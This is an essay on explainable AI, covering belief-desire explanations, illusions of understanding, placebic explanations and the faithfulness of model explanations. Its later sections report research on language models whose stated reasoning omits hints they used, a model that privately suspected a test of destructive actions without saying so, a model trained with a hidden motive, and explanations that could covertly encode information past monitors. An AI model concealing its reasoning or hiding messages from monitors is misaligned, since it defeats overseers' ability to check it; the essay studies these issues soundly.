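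Alshehri and colleagues built a system that explains such inferences. They first collected 864 explanations from people who had watched someone play one of two computer games and tried to work out the player's goal. They found 11 concepts in these explanations and combined them with Malle's model. To choose what to mention, the system uses a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of an observation = log (probability of the observation if the agent has this goal / probability if it does not)

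Suppose a player is pushing a box towards one of several storage places. If a push to the left is 60% likely when the player is heading for place A and 15% likely otherwise, its weight is log 4, because it is four times as likely under that goal. A move that is equally likely either way has a weight of log 1, which is zero. The system therefore mentions the push to the left. Its explanations matched people's in over 73% of the scenarios in one test. In later studies, people rated it as more explainable than the alternatives, and it was better at helping them decide whether a boat was fishing illegally.

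This system gives evidence for a goal, which is different from the agent's reason for acting. The push to the left shows that the player is heading for A, but the player's reason for pushing left is to reach A. The evidence answers a user who asks "why do you think so?" but not one who asks "why did it do that?" and wants the reason.

Inferring beliefs and goals from an agent's behaviour could extend folk-psychological explanation to agents that are not built around explicit goals, including those that run on large language models. The goal-plan method can't be applied directly to a language model, because the model has no tree to search. Winikoff mentions work in which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build a graph of an opaque agent's observed behaviour and then ascribe beliefs and intentions to the agent. Such a graph can justify the claim that an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal,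 but it doesn't show whether the goal played any part in the agent's computation.

### Whether talk of beliefs and desires is misleading

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the usual reply to the natural objection that such explanations are false because machines don't want or believe anything. One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its code, but that would take far too long. It is much easier to treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules, and to work out its best move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and thinks it is justified wherever it makes behaviour easier to predict.

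Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that someone who takes this stance towards a robot doesn't have to believe that the robot's beliefs really exist. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a cartoon, where viewers understand that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks without thinking that he is real.

The objection is even weaker for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The rescue drone's explanation, "my battery is low", reports a value that the program stored and used to choose its action. The explanation also has no mental verb, just as people can leave out "she thought" when they explain someone's action.

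*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) defends the same kind of explanation for neural networks that classify or score people. Zerilli starts with human decisions. If a council bans tall buildings, residents can assess the decision from the council's stated beliefs and aims, without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains. He argues that a machine that takes over a human's job should normally have to meet the same standard. An explanation is good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs.

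He illustrates this with a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its beliefs, in his sense, are the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it has learned, for example that people over 21 who committed very serious offences are high-risk. Its only desire is to assign a score, which he admits is trivial. If an explanation showed that the network associated Hispanic heritage with crime, the prisoner could challenge the score without knowing anything more about how the network works. He also uses the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the images. Its "belief" that snow indicates a wolf is plainly a bad reason for classifying an animal as one.

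Zerilli allows for exceptions. Engineers need more detail to repair a faulty system, and sometimes a belief can't be judged without further knowledge. For example, one network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often, apparently because doctors treat them more aggressively. Anyone who knew only the network's belief might have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

Zerilli's argument supports short explanations better than it supports mental language. "The model relied on snow" is as brief as "the model believed that snow indicates a wolf", and predicts the same mistakes. Zerilli concedes that an explanation without mental terms would do equally well if it were as brief and as accurate. Mental language is most useful when it adds a prediction, such as that a chess program will find another way to win if its opponent blocks the first one. A network that scores prisoners doesn't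 look for other ways to reach a goal. Zerilli also assumes that a classifier is too simple to have hidden motives, which may not hold for more capable agents.

A more practical objection is that people may take such talk too far, even if they don't think the machine is conscious. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man or woman tries to deceive a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looks away. Of the viewers, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the human was trying to deceive it. According to Thellman and de Graaf, robots arguably can't reason about other minds in this way. The mistake may also have affected the viewers' behaviour, since those who made it were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation.

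Such misreadings can arise even when the robot gives no explanation, so avoiding mental language would not prevent them all. Thellman and de Graaf think robots should help people attribute the right mental states. For instance, a robot could explain that it looked under the first cup because it had last seen the ball there. This would tell the viewer what the robot knew without suggesting suspicion.

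Gyevnar and colleagues are also concerned that, after an accident, a company could describe its car's decision as if a human driver had made it, and so draw attention away from the responsibility of the people who designed the car. "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may be a helpful summary for a passenger, but an investigator would also need to know who decided how cautious the car should be.

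## Feeling informed and being informed

Much of the evidence about which explanations people want comes from asking them, but their answers have been poor predictors of what they learn. In the blood-alcohol studies, people often preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones, but mostly predicted the app's output no better with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. In Winikoff's trial, preferences changed from one scenario to the next. Psychologists have also found that people misjudge how well they understand things, which is a more general reason to be wary of such ratings.

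### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood familiar things such as zippers, can openers and helicopters. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
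3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
4. They answered a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

People's first ratings of their understanding tended towards the upper end of the scale. The ratings fell after people tried to write an explanation, and fell again after the question. After reading the expert's account, people judged that their original understanding had been shallow. Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that many were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with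 607 people.

People judge fairly accurately how well they know facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. They mainly misjudge their understanding of how and why things work, which is what explainable AI is meant to explain.

Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. They confuse what they can see when an object is in front of them with what they remember about it. If they can name a car's brakes and say what brakes are for, they assume they also know how the brake lines and pads work. They rarely have to explain such things, so they seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge, and it is hard to say when an explanation of a complex thing is complete. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing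 how it works.

People rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, and the usual account is that the attempt shows them what they don't know about it. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, so its size doesn't measure exactly how much a person had overestimated their understanding.

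Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. Understanding is an ability, which people show by controlling, predicting or explaining something. The sense of understanding is a feeling that signals when people know enough and can stop looking. They need this signal because nobody has time to understand everything fully. But if an explanation sets off the feeling too early, a loan applicant may never ask the follow-up question that would have revealed a mistake in her records.

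### Confidence in understanding a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who use feature attributions. Participants imagined they were private lenders on a website where people request loans. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. A table showed 16 requests, with cells shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, according to their SHAP values.

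Chromik and colleagues followed Miller's advice in designing the display. Users could sort the table to contrast borrowers and enter an invented borrower to see what the model would predict. The program left out effects of less than one percentage point.

Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and another 107 took part online without one. The online group first studied the predictions without explanations. Both groups explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model works, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw how they had done. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

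| Stage | Mean rating, with moderator | Mean rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | n/a | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants averaged 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

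Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only when a moderator was present. The online participants spent less time writing, and they lost confidence only when they saw their results. Answering the questions didn't lower the ratings in either group, so people apparently don't notice they are guessing until someone tells them the answers.

The study shows that people were overconfident after using the explanations, but not that the explanations increased their overconfidence. Nobody took the test before seeing the SHAP values, so the first rise in the online ratings may have been justified. The study also did not test the display without the features based on Miller's advice, so those features may have reduced the illusion even though they did not prevent it.

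Chromik and colleagues suggest a reason feature attributions could lead users to overestimate their understanding of a model. A user who knows which features the model uses, and how much each counted for a few borrowers, may think she knows how it works for all borrowers. But features can interact, so one that matters a great deal for some borrowers may hardly matter for others.

In 2021 Cadario and colleagues asked people to explain how either a doctor or an AI system detects whether a mark on the skin might be cancerous. Trying to explain the doctor's process made people realise that they understood it less well than they had thought, but this effect was weaker for the AI system. The illusion of understanding may be harder to dispel when it concerns AI. People may also have claimed less understanding of the AI in the first place, which would have left less room for their ratings to drop.

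The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they could quickly look up with a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. If so, a chatbot that can explain a decision on request might make users feel informed before they have asked it anything.

### Reasons with no content

People can also feel that they have received an explanation when they have only heard something that sounds like one. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published experiments on what they called placebic information. In the best known, someone asked to go ahead of another person at a photocopier, giving the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses one. People tended to accept this empty reason when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues proposed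 that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. The participants in the student-dropout study, who took longer over a decision when the AI disagreed with them, may have done the same.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebic explanations on a task most people find unfamiliar: choosing the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. People who claim later get larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long they will live. For married couples it can also depend on the difference between the spouses' benefits.

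Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people equally into three groups. Everyone practised on ten imaginary cases and saw the best claiming ages after each. One group received nothing else. Another also received placebic explanations, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run, which only repeats that 70 is the best age. The third also received what the researchers call actionable explanations, for instance that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

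| Explanation | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had received placebic ones (p = 0.0025). They also made smaller errors than people who had received no explanation, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger bonuses than either of the other groups. People who had received placebic explanations did no better than those who had received none.

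The ratings hardly reflected this. On a seven-point scale of satisfaction with the AI agent, the placebic and actionable groups' averages were equivalent, which Shymanski and colleagues defined as within half a point. They conclude that users found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but this goes further than their evidence, because only one of the three statements behind the score was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and working with it. On three separate statements about whether the explanations had helped, the researchers could show neither that the groups differed (p = 0.09) nor that they were equivalent, so people may have partly noticed that the placebic explanations were empty.

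People who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between rating and error). The ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but they may have reflected how well people felt they had done more than the explanations they had read.

Shymanski and colleagues drew on Miller's review to write the actionable explanations, which they aimed to make conversational, contrastive and useful. But these explanations differed from the placebic ones mainly in telling people something new, so the experiment shows that content helps but not whether contrast or a conversational style does. Participants were also learning about the subject rather than about how a program works, as in the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues.

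The earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues summarise disagree about how much empty, or "placebic", explanations from a machine influence people. Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that placebic explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. But Bingjie Liu found that they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when people judged whether the moderation of online comments was biased.

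These results are a reason to include a placebic group when testing a new kind of explanation. If people trust a program more with an explanation than without one, the cause could be the explanation's content or just that the program offered a reason. Very few studies in explainable AI have included a placebic group.

### Data scientists and their tools

Even experts can be satisfied with a weak explanation. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists interpretability tools for a model that used features such as age, education and marital status to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount. As Chromik and colleagues describe the study, the data scientists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. They tended to decide quickly that the model was sound because the charts seemed to make sense. Mueller and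 colleagues add that users typically did not use the tools as the designers had intended.

This finding weakens the defence that feature attributions are meant for developers, who know how to read them. An explanation that a developer builds to suit herself may mislead her too. But the finding is about how data scientists used the tools, and doesn't show that they would have found more problems without them.

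Ylikoski gives reasons to expect scientists to have the illusion too. They have the same minds as everyone else, and their journals set detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. They also have no expert explanation to compare their own with. Rozenblit and Keil could end their experiment by showing people how a zipper works. For a large neural network, often nobody can write that explanation, so a data scientist's confidence may go uncorrected for a long time.

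### Choosing a measure

Researchers can test whether an explanation works by asking people how satisfied they are with it or by testing what they can do. In 2018, Robert Hoffman and colleagues published a widely used satisfaction scale after checking that its questions covered what the scale was meant to measure. It is therefore a sound measure of satisfaction, but not of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues treated satisfaction, a user's mental model (their picture of how the system works) and performance as separate things to measure.

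| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction scale | Whether people like an explanation and feel it tells them enough | Whether they understand the system |
| Predicting the system's output | Whether they know what it will do in cases like those tested | Whether they know why, or could predict it in unusual cases |
| Explaining it back | Which features and connections they think matter, including mistaken ones | Whether they can use what they have written |
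| Acting on it | Whether their decisions improve | Whether they understood the system, learned the subject or just followed advice |

The choice matters especially for designs drawn from social science, since much of that research describes which explanations people give and accept. Students in Lombrozo's experiments, for example, often found one disease a more satisfying explanation than two, even when the pair was more likely. A program that copies such preferences should do well on a satisfaction scale. A good score would be fair evidence that the preference extends to machines, but not that such explanations help people understand the program.

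Prediction tests come closer to testing that claim, but their results depend on which cases are used. Someone who believes the wolf classifier recognises wolves by their faces will predict its output correctly for every photograph of a wolf in snow. To find out whether an explanation has corrected the belief, a researcher would have to include a photograph of a wolf on grass. The test also needs a group that receives no explanation, since people can often predict a program's output from what they already know about the subject.

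Asking people to explain the system themselves can directly reveal such a false belief, and might show whether they remember a contrast or a cause. However, people can repeat the program's words without being able to apply them, or may predict what it will do without being able to say how they do so.

Tests of action are the most relevant if an explanation is meant to improve decisions. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither people's ratings nor tests of their mental models predict how well a person and an AI will perform together, so researchers should measure their joint performance. But joint performance can rise because people defer to an accurate AI, so a study has to include cases where the AI is wrong and report them separately.

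In 2021 van der Waa, Nieuwburg and two colleagues compared two further kinds of explanation, rules and examples. A rule might tell a loan applicant that the bank refuses anyone who scores below 3, while an example might show her a similar applicant whom it refused. She might find the example easier to relate to but need the rule to predict her next result, so the example could score higher on a satisfaction scale and the rule on a prediction test. Van der Waa and colleagues also criticised many other researchers for relying heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, which makes methods hard to compare across studies.

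Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. In Chromik and colleagues' study, SHAP values significantly improved the online group's sense of understanding after they explored the explanations. Once the same people had seen their test results, their average rating was more than a point lower. By asking at that later stage, researchers would at least learn what people think of an explanation once they know how much they learned from it.

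## Human-like explanations and faithfulness to the model

An explanation can satisfy people, and even help them decide better, without describing how the program reached its output. The risk of such a mismatch is greatest for explanations modelled on the ones people give each other. People want one or two causes that fit what they already know, preferably involving a purpose, but a neural network may compute its output through thousands of small interactions that its users have no words for. Any short account of such a computation has to change something about it, and some changes do more harm than others.

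### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. If developers train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a classifier, its output will sound like a person's reasons, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the classifier reached its decision.

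In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. She might discount the explanation if it looked odd, but if it is plausible and unfaithful, which they think may be the worst case, she will rely on reasons the model never used.

They also argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a more extreme problem. Feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random settings,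 which have learned nothing. (The salmon was in a brain scanner in 2009, and a standard analysis found that it responded to photographs of people.)

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking words. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

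Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they did not necessarily endorse. There is a reason to doubt each of them:

| Assumption | Test | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | A method should explain both models alike | Two ways of adding numbers give the same sums |
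| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar | Explanations of near-identical cases with the same output should match | A model could reach the same output by two routes |
| Each part of the input contributes independently | Deleting the top-ranked parts should change the output, and deleting the lowest-ranked should not | Fever and cough interacted in the sickness score |

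A short explanation of a complicated model always loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), indirect tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

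### What human approval rewards

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already warned about judging explanations by how people respond to them. Jacovi and Goldberg's reference list marks the paper as withdrawn. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit the user. "Persuasive" is not always a criticism, because it includes explanations shortened so that people can follow them.

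Researchers who choose between explanation methods by users' reactions risk favoring explanations that match users' expectations, because users trust these more and understand them better. If users misunderstand the model, an explanation that fits their misunderstanding can score higher than a more faithful one. Researchers then publish the methods that score best, and others copy them. Eventually, nobody can tell whether a method succeeded because its explanations were clear or because they matched what users already believed.

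Herman did not run an experiment, but some later results fit the warning. The participant who wrote that being unemployed was the only reason that mattered would probably have approved of any explanation that mentioned unemployment, whether or not the model had used it. When Lai and colleagues greyed out the words that people considered irrelevant to a film review, they greyed out words that had influenced the model.

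### Leaving out, simplifying and inventing

Critics of human-like explanations sometimes treat every departure from the full computation as unfaithful. It helps to separate three kinds of departure. Take the loan applicant who scored 2 when the bank required 3. (Her score was her income in thousands divided by 10, minus 2 for each missed payment.)

| What the explanation does | Example | Is it faithful? |
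|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a true cause | "You missed a payment, and would otherwise have got the loan." | Yes, as far as it goes |
| Simplifies the causes | "We refuse people who miss payments." | Roughly, but it is wrong about applicants who earn 50,000 or more and missed only one |
| Cites something that played no part | "You have changed jobs too often." | No |

Only the invented reason is unfaithful in every case. Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on who relies on it. The simplification in the table would not harm this applicant, but it could stop someone with a higher income from applying.

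Even so, an explanation can mislead badly just by leaving something out. Suppose the bank's formula also deducts 0.2 from everyone who lives in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. An applicant from the district earns 50,000 and has missed one payment.

| Case | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant as she is | 5 − 2 − 0.2 = 2.8 | Refused |
| Without the missed payment | 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 | Approved |
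| Without the deduction for her district | 5 − 2 = 3 | Approved |

A program that mentions only the largest contributions will cite her income and the missed payment but leave out the district, which counted a tenth as much as the missed payment. Everything it tells her is true, but the district also changed the outcome and is the only factor she might be able to challenge in court.

Deleting the lowest-ranked factor would expose this, because the decision would change when the explanation implies it shouldn't. Deleting the top-ranked factors would not, since the explanation correctly implies that the decision would change without the missed payment. A bank could test every refusal by deleting the lowest-ranked factor, and could require the explanation to include any factor on a list of improper ones, however small, if removing it would reverse the decision.

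### True explanations that suggest a false story

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg found that even explanations that are faithful by the usual definition can mislead people. They studied programs that classify text in two steps. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers considered the highlights faithful because the predictor demonstrably had no other input.

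One of their examples is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The program wrongly classifies it as negative. Suppose "Iran" is the stronger sign of a negative review in the training data, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict. The selector was trained on highlights made by people, who avoid citing a country as a reason. It can therefore choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which will reliably give the same verdict. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor read, but a user will think the program made an innocent mistake about one word.

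The selector could also pass on its decision in a code, for example by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to guess the decisions of three such programs from the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This shows that nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using the positions, but it doesn't prove that they did.

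Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to people's habit of attributing intentions, which Heider and Simmel demonstrated with moving shapes. People who see a highlight assume that the program either summarised the text before deciding or picked out evidence for a decision it had already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the program behaves the way people assume.

They propose changing the program to fit the assumption about evidence:

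1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector highlights some words as evidence for that decision.
3. The program checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone.

The selector can no longer affect the decision, because the predictor has already made it. The program is also as accurate as a model that reads the whole input, whereas the older two-step programs usually made more mistakes than such a model, about three times as many in one comparison.

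The check doesn't guarantee that a highlight shows all the evidence, though. If "disappointed" is enough on its own for a negative verdict, the highlight passes without showing "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the highlighted words support the decision. People draw conclusions from which causes an explainer mentions, so a program would have to make clear that the highlight may leave some out.

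Users can find out more by testing words they choose. In one case, a model labelled a business article about Siemens phones as science and technology. The model would have labelled the article correctly without its headline, but any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" was enough to change its answer.

### How a language model adds two numbers

Language models make the problem harder because they can produce a fluent explanation of anything, including themselves. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes what happens inside its model Claude when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying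 the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Its explanation that it carried the 1 is highly plausible, since most readers would have done the same, but carrying seems to have played no part in its calculation. A program that did carry the 1 would give the same sum, so identical outputs are poor evidence that two systems reason in the same way.

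The model's accounts are sometimes right. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network too. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

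These are case studies of one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes them more fully. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Whether models' stated reasons match their computation

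*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt that a model's explanations are faithful. The model computes its explanation after its answer, and nothing guarantees that this second computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The model could construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

The most common test of faithfulness changes the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". If adding "secretly" changes the model's judgement of Jordan, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average,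 and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Such a test can show that a stated account leaves out something that mattered, but not why. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that the text would look the same whether the computation behind the explanation ignored the hint or used it without mentioning it.

Models' reports about their own state have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changes in wording shifted these reports even though the state, as far as the researchers could measure its effects, stayed the same.

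*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better results. It measures how much more accurately someone can predict a model's behaviour after reading the model's explanation of itself. The explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. If a model were only making up a plausible story, a stronger model should have made up one at least as good. This is evidence that models have some access to their own reasons, but a helpful explanation can still leave out a hint the model used or misdescribe how it added two numbers.

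*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, but that now looks too strong. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. They found an internal pattern for "soccer" and replaced it with the one for "rugby". Claude then answered "rugby", which shows that its report depended on the internal state it was reporting.

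But such patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model is less able to report the rest. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its report came from a pattern that it did not use to write Spanish, so a report can be genuine without describing how the model does most of its work.

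### Translating internal activity into text

One response is to stop relying on the model's own account and read its internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that his team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

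Lindsey argues that faithfulness is an urgent problem because a model's stated reasons can reveal less when it writes down less of its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of the model translates a list of internal numbers into a passage of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. No person rates the text, so the method avoids the pressure to please people that worried Herman.

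The translations have revealed information missing from the models' written output. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. In ordinary conversations, they showed such signs less than 1% of the time. In another trial, an automated auditor tried to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them.

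The translations can also be wrong. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text the model had read. Researchers can catch this mistake by checking the text, but they can't as easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) acknowledges that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being interpretable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could pass information through odd choices of wording, much as a selector could through the positions of its highlights. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across translations and try to confirm them by other methods.

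### Do people explain themselves any better?

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what caused a choice, and instead name whatever seems a likely cause. People who only heard about a situation tended to suggest the same causes as those who had been in it.

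Claude's account of carrying the 1 looks like the same mistake. Language models may even do slightly better than Nisbett and Wilson's participants when self-explanations are compared with outsiders' guesses, since the models' explanations of themselves were more informative than explanations of them by other models.

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more of machines than of people. Courts and employers accept a person's stated reasons without looking inside the brain, and Zerilli later defended explaining machines' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires on similar grounds. The argument works against anyone who rejects a program merely because nobody can follow every step of its computation, but less well as a defence of invented reasons. If a loan officer gave a false reason for a refusal, the applicant would have a complaint even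 if the officer believed it.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Practical considerations support their view. A bank can rerun its model with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes, but it can't repeat a loan officer's decision under the same conditions. One model may also decide a million applications, so a single hidden fault does far more damage. People can partly correct for each other's false reports because they know from experience how vanity or prejudice affects a decision, but they have no such experience with neural networks. If human reports are unreliable, that is a reason to check both human and machine decisions without relying on the decision-maker's own explanation, and this is often easier to do for a machine.

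The philosopher Will Fleisher offered a different defence in 2022. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models they know to be false, such as the model of a gas as points that never attract each other. Fleisher thinks the simple models that explainable AI fits to a black box can give real understanding in the same way, even though they work quite differently from the black box.

This is a good defence of simplifications such as LIME's weighted sum. But physicists know when the simple model of a gas stops working, for example at high pressure, while a loan applicant usually does not know where an explanation stops being accurate. Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, accepted in 2024 that falsehood alone is not the problem, but found that leading feature attribution methods and counterfactual explanations still fell short of successful idealisation.

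Carrying the 1 is not a good idealisation of Claude's addition either. It predicts the correct sums but would mislead anyone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, with the right last digit and the wrong tens digit. In Claude, an error could come from the estimate, the last digit or the way the two combine.

### A faithful record and a short answer

The demands for a short answer and a faithful one conflict less if a program does not try to meet both with the same text. Herman proposed producing the most faithful explanation first and adapting it to the user afterwards. For example, a program could fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it off at ten. Researchers could measure how well the full tree matches the model without asking anyone's opinion, and test only the shorter version on people. Combined with the check that Jacovi and Goldberg added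 to highlights, this suggests a procedure:

1. **Record.** Keep the inputs, the version of the model, the output and the results of any reruns with changed inputs.
2. **Select.** Choose one or two causes from the record to suit the user's question.
3. **Check.** Confirm each claim against the record or by running the model again.
4. **Open the record.** Let the user ask for more, and let someone other than the bank inspect what the short answer left out.

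The first three steps could still give the applicant from the penalised district a short, true answer about her missed payment. The fourth protects her because an auditor could find the deduction even if she never thought to ask about it. It works only if auditors look, and banks may resist because a detailed record could reveal trade secrets or help people game the system.

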